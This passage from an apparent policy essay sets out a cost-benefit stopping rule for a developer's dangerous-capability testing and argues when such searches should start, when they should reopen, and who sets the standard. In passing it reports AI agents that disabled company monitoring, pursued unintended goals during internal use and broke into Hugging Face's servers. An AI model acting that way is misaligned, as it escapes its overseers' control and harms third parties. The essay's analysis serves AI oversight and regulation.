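Suppose that Heron has a 5 percent chance of having a dangerous capability, which is an invented figure, and that each test catches the capability half the time if it is there. Suppose also that a test costs $5 million, including the cost of delay, and that finding the capability prevents $2 billion of harm, net of the cost of fixes. Each clean result lowers the chance that Heron has the capability, so the next test is worth less.

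| Test | Chance of the capability beforehand | Value of the test | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5% | $50 million | $5 million |
| Second | 2.6% | $25.6 million | $5 million |
| Third | 1.3% | $13 million | $5 million |
| Fourth | 0.65% | $6.5 million | $5 million |
| Fifth | 0.33% | $3.3 million | $5 million |

Calder should keep testing until it finds something or has four clean results. On average, this search costs about $19 million and averts about $94 million of harm.

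Nobody knows the true figures, but even large errors in some of them would change the stopping point by only a few clean results. If finding the capability averted $20 billion instead of $2 billion, Calder should stop after seven clean results instead of four. If the logs had already raised the chance of the capability to 50 percent, it should stop after eight.

Shared faults change the answer much more. If a common flaw hides the capability from every test in 40 percent of dangerous models, the third test is worth only about $1.4 million, so Calder should stop repeating the test after two clean results. But the chance that the model is dangerous is still 2.1 percent. A different kind of test that caught half of the remaining cases would be worth about $21 million. A good stopping rule therefore has to take into account whether the next test could detect dangers that the previous one would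 miss.

The rule also depends on whose losses count. If Calder expected to bear only a tenth of the harm, the first test would be worth $5 million to Calder, exactly what the test costs, and the second would not be worth running.

### Writing the duty

#### Which hazards

The same calculation helps decide which hazards developers should have to test for. If finding a capability would avert $100 million of harm, the first test would cost $5 million but avert only $2.5 million of expected harm, so the law should not require it. Biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over a model could easily justify several expensive tests.

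To catch hazards missing from its list, the law could let a regulator add to the list and could require developers to spend some of their testing time on open-ended exploration.

#### Training, internal use or release

Most proposals tie the search to a model's release. By then the model may have been in use inside the company for months. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, warned that thieves could steal an unreleased model, employees could misuse it, and AI agents could pursue unintended goals during training or internal use. METR recommended testing for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. The Hugging Face attack eighteen months later confirmed its warning about unintended goals. A duty that began at release would not have applied to the research model, because OpenAI did not plan to release it.

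Tying the duty to a release date also leads to hurried tests. A launch involves hundreds of people, and a rival may release first, so safety staff come under pressure to finish the tests on time, even if they do them badly. They end up rushing to complete a document when they could be examining the model. A company might also keep a powerful model to itself for longer to avoid the requirement, which would leave outsiders knowing less about it.

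A regular schedule would ease that pressure. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting certain benchmark scores for internal models at each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They acknowledge the harder benchmarks are difficult to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. A law could put the full search on a similar schedule and let Calder release models in between, as long as they were not much more capable than the last one it tested.

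A schedule is weak because it relies on tests of an older model as evidence about a newer one. That works if models improve in small steps and developers keep a margin of safety. It would have worked badly for Mythos Preview, which was much better than its predecessor at writing exploits. A large jump in ability should therefore trigger a search at once.

A short test of the listed hazards when internal use begins, followed by a fuller search on a schedule, would catch more than a single test before launch. The start of internal use is also an imperfect trigger, because it creates its own deadline and staff may begin using a model gradually. Models that people can download also need a complete search before release. The duty to contain a model has to start before internal use, during training, when OpenAI's agents first learned to communicate.

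#### What reopens a search

In England, the prosecutor's duty to disclose continues until the case ends, so new evidence can reopen a question that seemed settled. An AI developer also needs to reopen its search of a model when circumstances change. For example, Calder might train Heron further, connect it to new tools or cut the price of using it, or a customer might report that Heron had completed half of an attack.

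Not every change justifies a new search. After four clean results, the chance of the capability is about 0.33 percent, and an ordinary software update would hardly change that. But if the customer's report raised the chance to 5 percent, Calder would be back at the first row of the table, and another test would be worth $50 million. The law could list the events that require a new search and let the developer decide whether to search after other events, as long as it records its reasons.

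#### Who sets the standard

If Calder chose the figures in the calculation, it could avoid testing. Assuming a 1 percent chance of danger and $500 million of harm averted, the first test would be worth $2.5 million, which is less than it would cost. A court could not easily dismiss either figure as absurd.

A regulator should therefore set the starting chance and the harm for each listed hazard, along with a minimum search that is required whatever the result of the calculation. Developers know more about what their tests cost and catch, so they could supply those figures for the regulator to check. This would allow for better tests as the science improves, while preventing developers from setting the assumptions they would be most tempted to skew in their own favor.

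#### Protection for those who look

A developer that searches honestly may give its opponents evidence to use against it. According to Boone, California's attorney general referred to OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that had disabled monitoring inside the company. METR's researchers write that they were aware their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced their judgement while drafting and editing it, but they stand by their conclusions.

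American environmental law offers a compromise. Since 1995 the EPA has waived much of the penalty for companies that discover a violation through a systematic audit, report it promptly and correct it. A company does not qualify if the violation caused serious actual harm, and the agency can still recover what the company gained by breaking the law.

An AI law could likewise provide that finding and reporting a dangerous capability would not by itself lead to a penalty. This protection should apply only if the search met the required standard, since otherwise Calder could qualify with its 2-million-token test. It should also end if Calder ignored what it found. The presumption against untested models would then put developers at a disadvantage if they didn't search, and those that searched properly would not be penalized for doing so.

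Rules that protect developers from penalties for what they find should not cover damage done during the search. OpenAI would not deserve a penalty for learning that its models could break into another company's servers. It could still be held responsible for running the test without its monitors and for letting the run continue after the alert on 27 June, and Hugging Face should be able to claim compensation for what the agents did.
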